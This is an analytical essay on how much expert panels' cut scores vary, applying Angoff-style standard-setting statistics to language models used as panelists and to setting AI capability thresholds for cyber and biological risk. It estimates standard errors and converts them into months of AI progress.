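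### The case for similar panelists

There is also a reasonable argument for choosing similar panelists. Panelists who know the subject and the examinees equally well should make fewer random mistakes, and a shared background makes them less likely to misunderstand the task. A panel unfamiliar with the subject might be diverse, but much of the variation in its judgments would be random error.

The best evidence for this comes from 40 mathematics teachers in Ankara, who judged a 20-item test for eighth-graders in *Mesleki Kıdemin Kesme Puanı Belirlemeye Etkisinin Genellenebilirlik Kuramı ile İncelenmesi* (a study of how seniority affects cut scores). Keser, Doğan and Soysal (2023) divided the teachers into 20 with up to ten years' experience and 20 with more, then repeated the analysis with only the ten most junior and the ten most senior. With the Angoff method, differences in strictness made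 up 27.7 percent of the variance among the 20 junior teachers and 23.4 percent among the 20 senior ones, but only 4.2 and 4.0 percent in the groups of ten.

If the total variance was about the same in all four groups, the groups of ten would have a calculated standard error 25 to 31 percent lower than the groups of 20, despite being half the size. Keser and colleagues conclude that panels should consist of senior teachers with similar lengths of service.

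Their data support the first part of this advice better than the second. The ten most senior teachers' years of service had a standard deviation of about 7, compared with 7.7 for all 20 senior teachers, so similar seniority is a weak explanation for such a large drop. With the Nedelsky method, the ten most junior teachers were the least consistent group. Their generalizability coefficient was zero, meaning that their average ratings did not reliably distinguish one item from another. Although they had similar careers, they evidently disagreed about which wrong answers a borderline pupil could rule out. Keser and colleagues recommend training such teachers properly for this method or leaving them off the panel.

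Even a real reduction in spread improves the cut score only if it outweighs the additional shared error. Suppose the members of a mixed panel have independent errors with a standard deviation of 7 marks, while the errors of a panel of close colleagues have a standard deviation of 5 marks but correlate at 0.3. With three members, the colleagues are more precise, with a standard error of 3.7 marks compared with 4.0. With five they are slightly less precise (3.3 compared with 3.1), and with 15 they are much less precise (2.9 compared with 1.8). Yet the colleagues' calculated standard error would be lower than the mixed panel's at every size, and with 15 members it would be 1.1 marks.

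The argument for similar panelists is strongest for very small panels, where random error dominates, and for tasks that only a narrow group can do competently. It weakens as the panel grows, because adding members reduces the random error that similarity was meant to reduce, but not the error the panelists share.

### Language models as panelists

Language models are an extreme case of panelists with a similar background, since their developers train them on much of the same text. In the 2026 comparison of faculty members and language models, the five models set cut scores of 66.2 (GPT), 66.7 (Claude), 67.8 (Grok), 71.9 (MedGemma) and 72.2 percent (DeepSeek). The standard deviation of the models' cut scores was 2.9 points, compared with 7.4 for the ten faculty members, so their standard error was also smaller, at 1.28 compared with 2.33.

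Five models are too few to establish that models in general disagree less than faculty do. The 95 percent interval for the models' true standard deviation runs from 1.7 to 8.3 points and includes the faculty's figure. Shared error could also cancel the models' apparent advantage. If the faculty members' errors are independent, the models' standard error is no longer the smaller one once their errors correlate at slightly more than 0.3. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be 3.1 points.

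The researchers warn that the models may have converged because their training data and designs are similar. They add that models and faculty saw the same records of the students' past grades, which could have drawn everyone towards the same cut score. The two panels' averages were 68.9 and 69.1. If both panels were unbiased and independent, with the standard errors the paper reports, their averages would fall within 0.2 points of each other only about 6 percent of the time. The shared information may have brought the averages closer together, or the closeness may have been luck.

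The models' explanations of their methods differed. DeepSeek's described using past grades to identify borderline students, Grok's described anticipating typical mistakes, and MedGemma's described working from item difficulty. These differences are weak evidence of independence, because the researchers asked for the explanations after the models had produced their ratings, and such explanations may not match how the models produced them.

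Each model rated the examination once. Running a model again is cheap, so an organiser might be tempted to assemble a panel of 100 from repeated runs. Write σ_m² for the variance between models and σ_e² for the variance between runs of the same model. With M models and k runs of each, the error variance is

σ_m²/M + σ_e²/(M × k)

More runs reduce only the second term. The study cannot separate the two variances, but suppose that runs of one model differ with a standard deviation of 1 point. The observed spread of 2.9 points then implies a standard deviation of about 2.7 between models. An analyst who treated 100 runs of one model as 100 panelists would calculate a standard error of 0.1 points. The actual standard error, across repetitions that might each use a different model, would be 2.7. Five models run once each would give a standard error of 1.3, and running each of them 20 times would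 lower it only to 1.2. These figures exclude any error that all the models share.

Repeated runs are therefore repeated measurements of one panelist. They show how much of a model's cut score is due to chance, and averaging them reduces that part. Someone who has already committed to one model and only wants to know whether it would give the same answer tomorrow can treat the runs as the relevant repetitions. But the runs cannot show what another model or another group of experts would have decided. If the operator sets the model to choose its most probable answer every time, the runs will be nearly identical and the calculated standard error will be close to zero.

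## How far experts disagree about AI capability thresholds

A panel setting a capability threshold for AI would have a task much like an Angoff panel's. Its members would imagine a borderline model instead of a borderline examinee, and look for the test score or demonstrated ability at which a model starts to give meaningful help towards a specified harm, such as a cyberattack or a deliberately caused epidemic. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) lists forms such a threshold might take for a model that looks for software flaws: a test score, a number of flaws found from a given list, or a human level of skill, such as a high-school student's. It advises developers to agree on the threshold while designing the test, to avoid debating it once the results come in.

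A panel setting an AI capability threshold would have less evidence to work from than most panels that set cut scores for tests, because its members might have to imagine both the model and the attack.

### Who sets the thresholds now

AI companies mostly set their own capability thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and concludes that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. For cyberattacks, a model meets Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives attackers "sufficient uplift" (extra help) to add expected harm "at severe scale". It meets OpenAI's High threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, and OpenAI's Critical threshold covers more autonomous attacks. Anthropic dropped the cyberattack category in February 2026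 without having settled on a threshold.

A model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. The companies disagree in a sense, but nobody can measure their disagreement as a distance on a scale, because one company describes what a model can do and the other describes the harm that would follow.

The thresholds that Anterola and colleagues quote are all stated in words, and none comes with a panel size, a range of expert opinion or a second panel's result. Two searches of preprints found no study that used the Angoff or bookmark method to set an AI capability threshold. The searches also found no replicate panels, although neither was designed to find them.

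Laws in California and New York require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Someone still has to judge which capabilities would make such harm likely. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds based on expected harm, but for cyberattacks they chose the inputs themselves to illustrate the method. They write that a mature version would use structured expert estimates and better data instead. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to support any number.

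*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, or standard test, of AI models' medical advice, does follow two standard-setting methods that derive a cut score from how people of known ability perform. Physicians answered 285 cases, a separate group of physicians scored the answers, and the developers based the pass mark on the results. Of the 135 physicians involved, 80 were residents, so a more senior group might have produced a different mark. The mark also describes good medical advice, so a threshold for dangerous help would need a different reference group.

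### Disagreeing about the risk and disagreeing about the threshold

Two experts can agree on how dangerous a capability is and still want different thresholds, because one of them tolerates more risk. Write R(x) for the risk an expert expects from a model with capability x, and L for the highest risk that expert would accept without stronger safeguards. The expert's threshold is the capability x* at which

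R(x*) = L

A forecasting survey measures R, while a standard-setting panel would produce a cut score, x*, which depends on both R and L. L often goes unstated in practice because capability thresholds, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, stand in for risk without expressing its likelihood and severity.

The gap between experts' thresholds also depends on the slope of R. If two experts accept the same L but their forecasts differ by a small amount ΔR, their thresholds differ by about ΔR divided by that slope. Where risk rises slowly with capability, a small difference in forecasts produces a large difference in thresholds.

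In the numerical studies described below, experts forecast risk or its components but do not choose a threshold. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) comes closer to the subject, reporting interviews in which researchers disagreed about whether red lines, which are thresholds that trigger a large response, would be an effective way to govern autonomous AI research. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. This disagreement is about whether a threshold can work, so it cannot be used to calculate a spread of proposed thresholds.

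### Two groups of cybersecurity experts

The research organisation SaferAI ran the study that most resembles a standard-setting exercise. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance that a criminal group using a language model would succeed at one step of an attack on a large company. The researchers put the chance without a model at 25 percent. The experts made their estimates for five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security exercises, assuming each time that the task was the hardest the model could solve. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest task and 330 minutes on the hardest.

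Of the 20 people invited from think tanks, universities, laboratories and government, 11 accepted, but two could not attend and two left after the first hour. The researchers excluded another two who had misread the question, which left five with a full set of answers. The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation and putting public- and private-sector members in both. For each task, the experts made individual estimates, spent five minutes reviewing and discussing one another's, and then revised their own.

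The paper prints every individual answer. The table gives the group averages, in percent, along with the median and range of everyone's final answers. For the first two tasks, Group A had four members and Group B had three, and each had one fewer after that.

| Fastest human time | Group A, first | Group A, final | Group B, first | Group B, final | Median and range, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
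| 7 minutes | 30.0 | 28.3 | 41.8 | 27.0 | 28 (25.5 to 30) |
| 42 minutes | 43.0 | 41.5 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 35 (27 to 45) |
| 123 minutes | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 32 (30 to 45) |
| 244 minutes | 51.7 | 58.3 | 33.5 | 33.0 | 55 (33 to 60) |
| 330 minutes | 70.0 | 71.7 | 37.5 | 38.0 | 70 (38 to 75) |

Discussion narrowed the range on the easiest task, mainly because one member of Group B lowered their answer from 75 percent to 30. On the hardest task, answers converged within each group but not between the groups. Group A's answers went from 65, 70 and 75 to 70, 70 and 75. Group B's went from 37 and 38 to 38 and 38, which on its own would suggest that experts agree perfectly. The gap between the group averages grew slightly, from 32.5 to 33.7 points, and the standard deviation of all five answers stayed at about 18 points.

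Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles and that real attacks are messier. One member of Group B, citing the discussion, wrote that it was better to ask whether a task resembled a real network than whether it was hard. The member wrote this with a first estimate for the last task, so by then even the first-round answers were not independent.

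Group membership may explain part of the gap. The two people who stayed in Group B to the end had given the two lowest answers on the first task, before any discussion. The groups were too small to separate the effect of discussion from the effect of membership. They also attended the same workshop and shared an introduction, so they were not full replicate panels.

Choosing a limit, L, on the criminals' chance of success turns the experts' answers into rough thresholds. If a regulator wanted stronger safeguards once a model raised that chance to 35 percent, the forecasts of all three remaining members of Group A would first reach the limit at the 42-minute task, and those of both remaining members of Group B at the 330-minute task. These thresholds differ almost eightfold in human solving time, although the two groups' final averages at the 42-minute task were only 14 points apart. If the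 limit were 40 percent, one Group A member's threshold would move to the 244-minute task, and neither Group B member's forecasts would reach the limit. SaferAI did not ask the experts for thresholds, and they might have rejected these, but the example shows that modest differences in forecasts can produce widely different thresholds.

For a larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. In two rounds, with a facilitated workshop in between, the experts estimated the inputs to a model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, including the number of attackers, the chance of success at each step and the damage. The procedure, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out, does not require experts to agree or even to change their first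 answers.

The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For quantities, their disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly arithmetic, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a number of attackers has no such limit.

The experts also tended to give wider ranges of uncertainty when their answers were further from the group's average, but the correlation averaged only 0.38, and ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. An expert's stated uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to how far another expert's answer would be from theirs.

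The researchers also simulated five experts by giving one language model five personas. The simulated experts disagreed less than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence of real agreement because they all came from the same model.

### Estimates that span orders of magnitude

Experts on biological risk have to estimate yearly probabilities that may be well below one percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent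 when they assumed that AI had matched the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

A later survey by the institute shows how far individuals differ, which a median alone does not. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a factor of 200.

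An ordinary standard deviation is misleading for answers like these, because it measures differences by subtraction. The gap between 0.005 and 0.05 percent is 0.045 points, which hardly registers beside the gap between 1 and 2 percent, although one is a tenfold disagreement and the other only a twofold one. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal distances. The analyst takes the base-10 logarithm of each answer and applies the usual s/√n formula to the results. Raising 10 to the power of the standard error turns it back into a factor by which to multiply and divide. Suppose that five experts estimate a yearly risk at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 percent:

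| | Ordinary scale | Log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.28% | 0.31% |
| Standard deviation | 4.33 points | 1.12 powers of ten |
| Standard error | 1.94 points | 0.50 powers of ten, a factor of 3.2 |
| 95 percent interval | −3.1% to 7.7% | 0.013% to 7.6% |

The ordinary interval includes negative probabilities. The ordinary average also depends heavily on one person's answer of 10 percent. Without that answer, it would fall from 2.28 to 0.35 percent, while the log-scale average would fall from 0.31 to 0.13 percent.

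A log scale also suits these estimates because they are products of several factors. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attacks, times the chance that one succeeds, times the harm if it does. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if experts' disagreements about the three factors are independent, their variances on the log scale add. If the answers for each factor have a standard deviation of half a power of ten, the answers for expected harm will have a standard deviation of √(3 × 0.25), or 0.87 powers of ten, which is a factor of about 7.

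The logarithmic scale cannot handle an answer of zero, and it suits small probabilities better than ones like the cyber experts' 38 to 75 percent, for which percentage points work well enough. In the biological survey, the lower quartile was one-sixtieth of the median and the upper quartile was only about three times the median, so even the logarithms of the answers did not follow a normal curve.

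Measuring disagreement with logarithms also leaves open how to combine the answers. Someone deciding how much harm to expect might reasonably prefer the ordinary average, which gives full weight to the possibility that the most worried expert is right. In SaferAI's larger study, the human experts' average for total risk was above the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also reports ordinary averages, from a three-round survey of 272 AI experts. On average, the experts put the probability that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years at 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4. That interval describes the average of a very large panel, and individual answers would vary far more. The 21.5 percent figure is not comparable with 0.3 percent either,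 because it covers five years and many kinds of harm, including financial losses above 100 billion dollars. Saeri and colleagues also caution that different experts may have had different harms in mind.

The spread between experts is also different from each expert's own uncertainty. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) had six subject experts and five superforecasters review a model of attacks by individuals. Righetti chose the subject experts for their differing published views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters. The typical respondent's 90 percent range covered about one order of magnitude for the number of people capable of an attack, two for the yearly chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. These ranges show how unsure each person was, whereas a standard error for the panel would be calculated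 from the variation between their central estimates. That variation was also considerable, since some respondents' ranges did not overlap.

Righetti's report also separates forecasts from thresholds unusually clearly. Righetti defined the capability thresholds in advance, and the reviewers then estimated the risk if AI crossed them. One threshold was a trial finding that AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science graduates to complete a specified laboratory procedure. For laboratory and planning help combined, the reviewers' median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. They did not say whether 10 percent was the right place for the threshold.

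The spread in thresholds implied by such forecasts depends on the rule for acceptable risk. If the limit on the yearly chance of an outbreak were 0.5 percent, at least a quarter of the people Parry and colleagues surveyed would have considered it already exceeded, while for another quarter the risk would have had to grow at least a hundredfold to reach it. If the rule were instead a doubling of each expert's own baseline, the differences between baselines would cancel out. The median respondent expected the risk to roughly double if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory work. But a doubling means little to someone who starts from 0.005 percent, so a rule based on ratios would bring the thresholds closer together by ignoring an important disagreement about how large the risk is.

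### Different backgrounds and new evidence

Parry and colleagues could check some of the forecasts. The nonprofit Active Site had run a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks over eight weeks, some with the internet alone and others also with mid-2025 language models. Before the results came out, each group of respondents predicted the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

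| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the work best, gave the most extreme medians, much as panelists who know a subject well may expect too much of a borderline examinee. With only 17 virologists, however, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

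Whether the virologists or the superforecasters expected more from AI depends on how uplift is measured. The virologists' median forecast of success was 10 points higher with AI, and the superforecasters' was 8 points higher, but those 8 points doubled the superforecasters' figure while the 10 points raised the virologists' by only a third. Panelists who have not agreed whether uplift means a difference or a ratio could disagree about a threshold for that reason alone.

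In the institute's 2025 study, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about how AI would change the risk. Righetti's two groups also had similar medians, and each group's uncertainty was much larger than the difference between the medians. But Righetti had shown everyone a draft with the report's estimates, which may have drawn both groups towards the same numbers.

The groups in the 2025 study agreed with each other but were wrong about when AI would match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

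Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues gave respondents the trial results and one another's forecasts, and 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the middle half of the answers covered a notably narrower range. Because respondents saw the results and the forecasts together, it is impossible to tell how much of the narrowing came from each. The same problem arises when testing panels see performance data and colleagues' ratings together.

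## An estimate for a small panel setting an AI threshold

Nobody appears to have run replicate panels on an AI capability threshold, so any estimate of its standard error has to borrow from educational and professional testing. The example below combines borrowed correlations with invented answers, so its results are only illustrative.

Six experts each choose the score on a 100-point benchmark of hacking tasks at which a model should need stronger safeguards. Their answers are 45, 55, 60, 60, 65 and 75, with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The usual standard error is 10/√6, or 4.1 points. With only six people, Student's t multiplier is 2.57, so the 95 percent interval is 60 ± 10.5, or 49.5 to 70.5.

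### Same people, similar people, or all qualified people

How far the threshold would move in a repetition depends on whether the panel would be the same six people, six others from the same professional community, or six people from any community with relevant expertise. The variance in one expert's answers from one occasion to another is σ_o². The variance between experts on the same panel is σ_p², which includes σ_o². As before, σ_g² is the variance of the panel effect. The variance between communities, such as academic security researchers and government analysts, is σ_c².

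| Who takes part in the repetition | Error variance | Standard error in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The same six experts | σ_o²/6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| Six others from the same community | σ_g² + σ_p²/6 | 7.7 |
| Six from one community, chosen at random from all of them | σ_c² + σ_g² + σ_p²/6 | 10.8 |

Each row adds sources of variation to the one above, so the standard error can only grow. The usual figure of 4.1 is the second row's standard error calculated without the panel effect.

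The first row uses data from clinicians who rated the same psychiatry questions twice, six months apart. Their ratings correlated at 0.59 to 0.74. If an AI expert's thresholds were equally stable, they would vary between occasions with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.74) to 10 × √(1 − 0.59), or 5.1 to 6.4 points. Dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 2.1 to 2.6 points. The correlations are only a rough guide here because they were for single items. George and colleagues also cite a study of clinical examinations with retest correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, which would bring the standard error below one point. But a second discussion among the same people might go differently, which would increase the standard error.

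A developer checking whether its own advisers are consistent needs only the first row, but a regulator who tells the public that experts have judged a capability dangerous needs the last row, because that claim is about experts in general.

### Where the correlations come from

The second and third rows assume that panelists' errors correlate at 0.3 and 0.5. The formula for shared error then simplifies to

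standard error = s × √(1/n + r/(1 − r))

For six panelists with an s of 10, this gives a standard error of 7.7 points when r is 0.3 and 10.8 when r is 0.5. The 95 percent intervals widen to 40–80 and 32–88, respectively.

Replicate panels give some support for the lower correlation. The first-round cut scores of the 2011 NAEP panels implied an r of about 0.2, and the same calculation with Measured Progress and WestEd's final-round figures gives about 0.3.

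Medical schools in Australia provide a second estimate. Ward, Chiavaroli and colleagues (2018), in *Standard setting in Australian medical schools*, compared the cut scores that nine schools set for the same 49 multiple-choice questions. Four schools set 50 percent, one set 55 and four set 60, although their students performed similarly. These nine cut scores have a variance of 25. Individual cut scores were available for 28 panelists at four of the schools and had a standard deviation of 7.32, or a variance of 53.6. With about six panelists per school,

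r + (1 − r)/6 = 25 / 53.6

so r is about 0.36. This is probably too high for panels that follow one procedure, because the schools used several methods, including Nedelsky and Ebel.

Other replicate panels imply lower or much higher values of r. The Praxis panels showed no sign of a large panel effect, while the Malaysian dentists' Angoff ratings of multiple-choice questions imply a correlation above 0.9. A panel effect can account for most of the error even when r is well below 0.3. With six panelists, it makes up half of the error variance when r is 0.14. The large panel effects that Clauser and colleagues found in four of their six exercises could therefore have come from lower correlations than those in the example.

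The case for a correlation of 0.5 is weaker. It assumes that cut scores differ between communities with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, which no replicate panels have measured for AI. The Australian data point to a smaller difference. The median cut score was 55 percent among the 20 panelists who knew the curriculum well and 60 percent among the other eight. A gap of 5 points between two groups corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5, which would raise the example's standard error only from 7.7 to 8.5. Even that gap is uncertain, because the second group was small and the difference was significant in only one of the two statistical tests that Ward and colleagues ran.

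### Other panel sizes and spreads

The next table gives the standard error for different numbers of panelists and different standard deviations of their answers. Each cell lists the values for correlations of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, in that order.

| Panelists | Standard deviation of 5 | Standard deviation of 10 | Standard deviation of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9, 4.4, 5.8 | 5.8, 8.7, 11.5 | 11.5, 17.5, 23.1 |
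| 6 | 2.0, 3.9, 5.4 | 4.1, 7.7, 10.8 | 8.2, 15.4, 21.6 |
| 12 | 1.4, 3.6, 5.2 | 2.9, 7.2, 10.4 | 5.8, 14.3, 20.8 |
| 24 | 1.0, 3.4, 5.1 | 2.0, 6.9, 10.2 | 4.1, 13.7, 20.4 |

Halving the spread of the panelists' judgments halves the standard error at any correlation r between them, provided the spread shrinks because the panelists have become more accurate. Doubling the panel from six to twelve reduces the standard error by 29 percent if the panelists are independent, by 7 percent if r is 0.3 and by 4 percent if r is 0.5.

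It is uncertain which column applies to AI. The estimates from SaferAI's five cybersecurity experts had a standard deviation of about 18 points on the hardest task, but the experts were forecasting a probability, not choosing a threshold. An observed standard deviation of 10 among six panelists is also compatible with a true value anywhere from 6.2 to 24.5.

### Converting the error into time

An error of 4 or 8 points on a benchmark is hard for someone planning safeguards to interpret. Dividing the error by the yearly rise in the best model's score gives how many years earlier or later a model would cross the threshold.

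Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In data from September 2026, the best model's score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score rises 3.5 points in about three months, so a threshold set 3.5 points too high delays the safeguards by that long.

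The ECI is not the benchmark in the example, and a point on one scale need not equal a point on another. If the best score on the example's benchmark also rose by 14 points a year, or by twice that, its standard errors would convert as follows:

| Correlation between panelists' errors | Standard error in points | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 3.5 months | 1.7 months |
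| 0.3 | 7.7 | 6.6 months | 3.3 months |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 9.3 months | 4.6 months |

The faster rate is a real possibility. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. When progress is faster, a given error amounts to fewer months, but developers also have fewer months to notice and correct it.

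The conversion works only on average, because scores rise in steps. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169. Thresholds of 170 and 174 would both have taken effect that day, but a threshold of 175 would not have taken effect until a later model reached it.

A model's own score is uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, a score of 162.5 with a 90 percent interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. With a standard error of 3.5 points in the threshold, the combined error is 4.0 points, or nearly three and a half months of progress at 14 points a year.

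An error in points is harder to convert into time on an ordinary benchmark, which stops at 100 percent, than on the ECI. Scores often climb slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top, so the same error corresponds to more time at either end than in the middle. The analyst should therefore use the rate of progress near the threshold.

### Features of AI evaluation that change the error

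Angoff panelists can remember students who barely passed or barely failed, but George and colleagues note that panelists often struggle to picture a borderline candidate, and they asked theirs to agree on a definition first. A panel setting an AI threshold may have no borderline cases to remember, because the threshold often lies beyond any existing model. Panelists who cannot picture the borderline may fall back on round numbers. One Australian panel that worked by consensus rated 39 of the 49 questions at 50 percent, whatever their difficulty. Such a panel looks unanimous, but another panel could just as easily settle on 60 percent.

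AI benchmarks may also contain few tasks near the threshold. METR (2026) wrote in January that even its revised set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Suppose the panel's average judgment of a task typically differs from a borderline model's actual chance of success by 20 points, and these errors are independent across tasks. With 100 tasks, this adds an error of 2 points and raises the example's total from 7.7 to 8.0. With ten tasks, it adds an error of 6.3 points and raises the total to 10.0.

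Tests also change. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, and Globaia, which republishes the scores, warns that earlier ones can move by a few points. According to Bogaart and colleagues, a new method of calculation in November 2026 moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. At 14 points a year, one point equals nearly four weeks. Organisers could limit this problem by setting the threshold at a fixed distance from a named model, so that it moves with the scale. Revisions don't always have much effect, however. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time for the length of task that models can complete rose only from 195.8 to 196.5 days.

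A precise definition could reduce the error. An AI panel can specify the attacker's skill, the target, the budget and what counts as success, whereas a "minimally competent student" remains vague. If such a definition halved the variance of the panel effect, the example's standard error would fall from 7.7 to 6.2. Organisers would need to make sure panelists used the definition. Ward and colleagues' schools shared a definition of a minimally competent student, but of the ten that set standards by judging the questions, only three held a session to practise applying it.

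Direct trials could help more, because they test the panelists' beliefs about risk. Suppose a trial shows that a model scoring 50 gives novices no meaningful help, and the expert who answered 45 moves to 55. The average rises to 61.7, the standard deviation falls to 7.5 and the usual standard error falls to 3.1. A trial can also correct a mistake that all six experts share, which discussion among them might never expose. But errors in a trial carry over to every panel that sees it, and a trial with novices may reveal little about skilled attackers.

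### When the panel includes nearly every expert

Some threats are so specialised that only a handful of people understand both the threat and the models. If six of the eight such people in the world sit on the panel, it seems odd to treat them as a sample from a large population. Statisticians have a correction for this case. When n people come from a population of N, the usual standard error shrinks by a factor of

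√(1 − n/N)

If six of the eight attend, the factor is 0.5, and the standard error falls from 4.1 to 2.0 points. If all eight attend, the standard error is zero.

This is correct if the aim is to find the average of what those eight people think today. Nobody reports a sampling error for a court's vote, because the judges who voted are the court. A regulator could likewise decide that these eight experts have the authority to set the threshold.

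But the eight experts might answer differently on another day, and a different facilitator or first speaker might change the outcome of their discussion. The correction removes neither source of variation. If the panel effect in the example came entirely from discussion, reconvening all eight would still give a standard error of nearly 7 points. A threshold meant to last for years will also remain in use after the field's membership has changed, and people who enter the field later may disagree with the present eight.

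Members of a small field may also share more error than members of a large one, since they read the same papers and work on the same projects.

Panels seldom include everyone in the field. SaferAI invited 20 people to its first workshop and got complete answers from five. Even if those 20 had been the whole field, the correction would have reduced the standard error by only 13 percent.

### Comparing the remedies

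The next table shows the results of applying several remedies to the example. The first column of results is for repetitions in which panelists are recruited from the same communities, and the second is for repetitions in which they could be recruited from any community. Both columns assume that discussion sways a panel of three no more than it sways a panel of six.

| Design | People | Same communities | Any communities |
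|---|---|---|---|
| One panel of six from one community | 6 | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| One panel of twelve from one community | 12 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| Two separate panels of three from one community | 6 | 6.2 | 9.8 |
| Two separate panels of six from one community | 12 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| One panel of six, two from each of three communities | 6 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Two separate panels of six, each recruited that way | 12 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

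Adding panelists helps least. Harrison concluded that about ten are enough for Angoff procedures like the one in the Hawaii experiment. Increasing the example's panel to ten would lower the standard error from 4.1 to 3.2 if errors were independent, but only from 10.8 to 10.5 if they correlated at 0.5.

Splitting the same six people into two panels requires little more than a second room and facilitator, and it reduces the error more than adding six people to one panel. The gap between the two panels' results can also serve as a warning. Two panels of six from the same community would differ by about 9 points on average if r were 0.3, and by about 5 if errors were independent. One pair of panels is too little evidence to estimate r, but a gap of 20 points would be a good reason to delay adopting the threshold.

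Recruiting a more varied panel is the only remedy that reduces the differences between communities, although it makes the panel look less precise. The standard deviation of the experts' answers would be about 12 instead of 10, so the usual standard error would rise from 4.1 to 4.9, but the actual standard error would fall from 10.8 to 8.9.

Recording first-round judgments prevents analysts from understating the threshold's error, though it does not change the threshold or the error itself. If discussion drew the six experts halfway towards their own average, an analyst with only the final answers would calculate an error of 2.0 instead of 4.1. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods*, a study of the 2022 Korean medical licensing examination, plots how 14 panelists' cut scores converged on one score over repeated discussions. Readers can therefore see how much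 the panelists disagreed at the start. A panel setting an AI threshold could publish the same information with almost no extra work.

A safety margin places the working threshold below the panel's average, which makes it less likely that the threshold is too high but doesn't reduce the error in the average. To be 95 percent confident that the working threshold is no higher than the long-run average, the organisers would subtract 2.02 standard errors. That is 8.2 points if panelists' errors are independent, 15.5 if they correlate at 0.3 and 21.8 if they correlate at 0.5, giving working thresholds of about 52, 44 and 38. An organiser who wrongly assumed independence would subtract 8.2 points and expect 95 percent confidence, but would have about 83 percent at a correlation of 0.3 and 76 percent at 0.5.

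Two of the Australian schools moved their cut scores in the other direction, adding a margin for measurement error to the pass mark. A higher pass mark protects patients from students who know too little. Lowering an AI threshold brings in safeguards sooner, but developers may then have to restrict models that did not need it. At 14 points a year, a margin of 8.2 points brings the safeguards forward by about seven months, and one of 21.8 points by about 19. Choosing between these margins means weighing months of unnecessary restrictions against the harm a model might do before the safeguards applied, which the spread of the experts' answers cannot settle.
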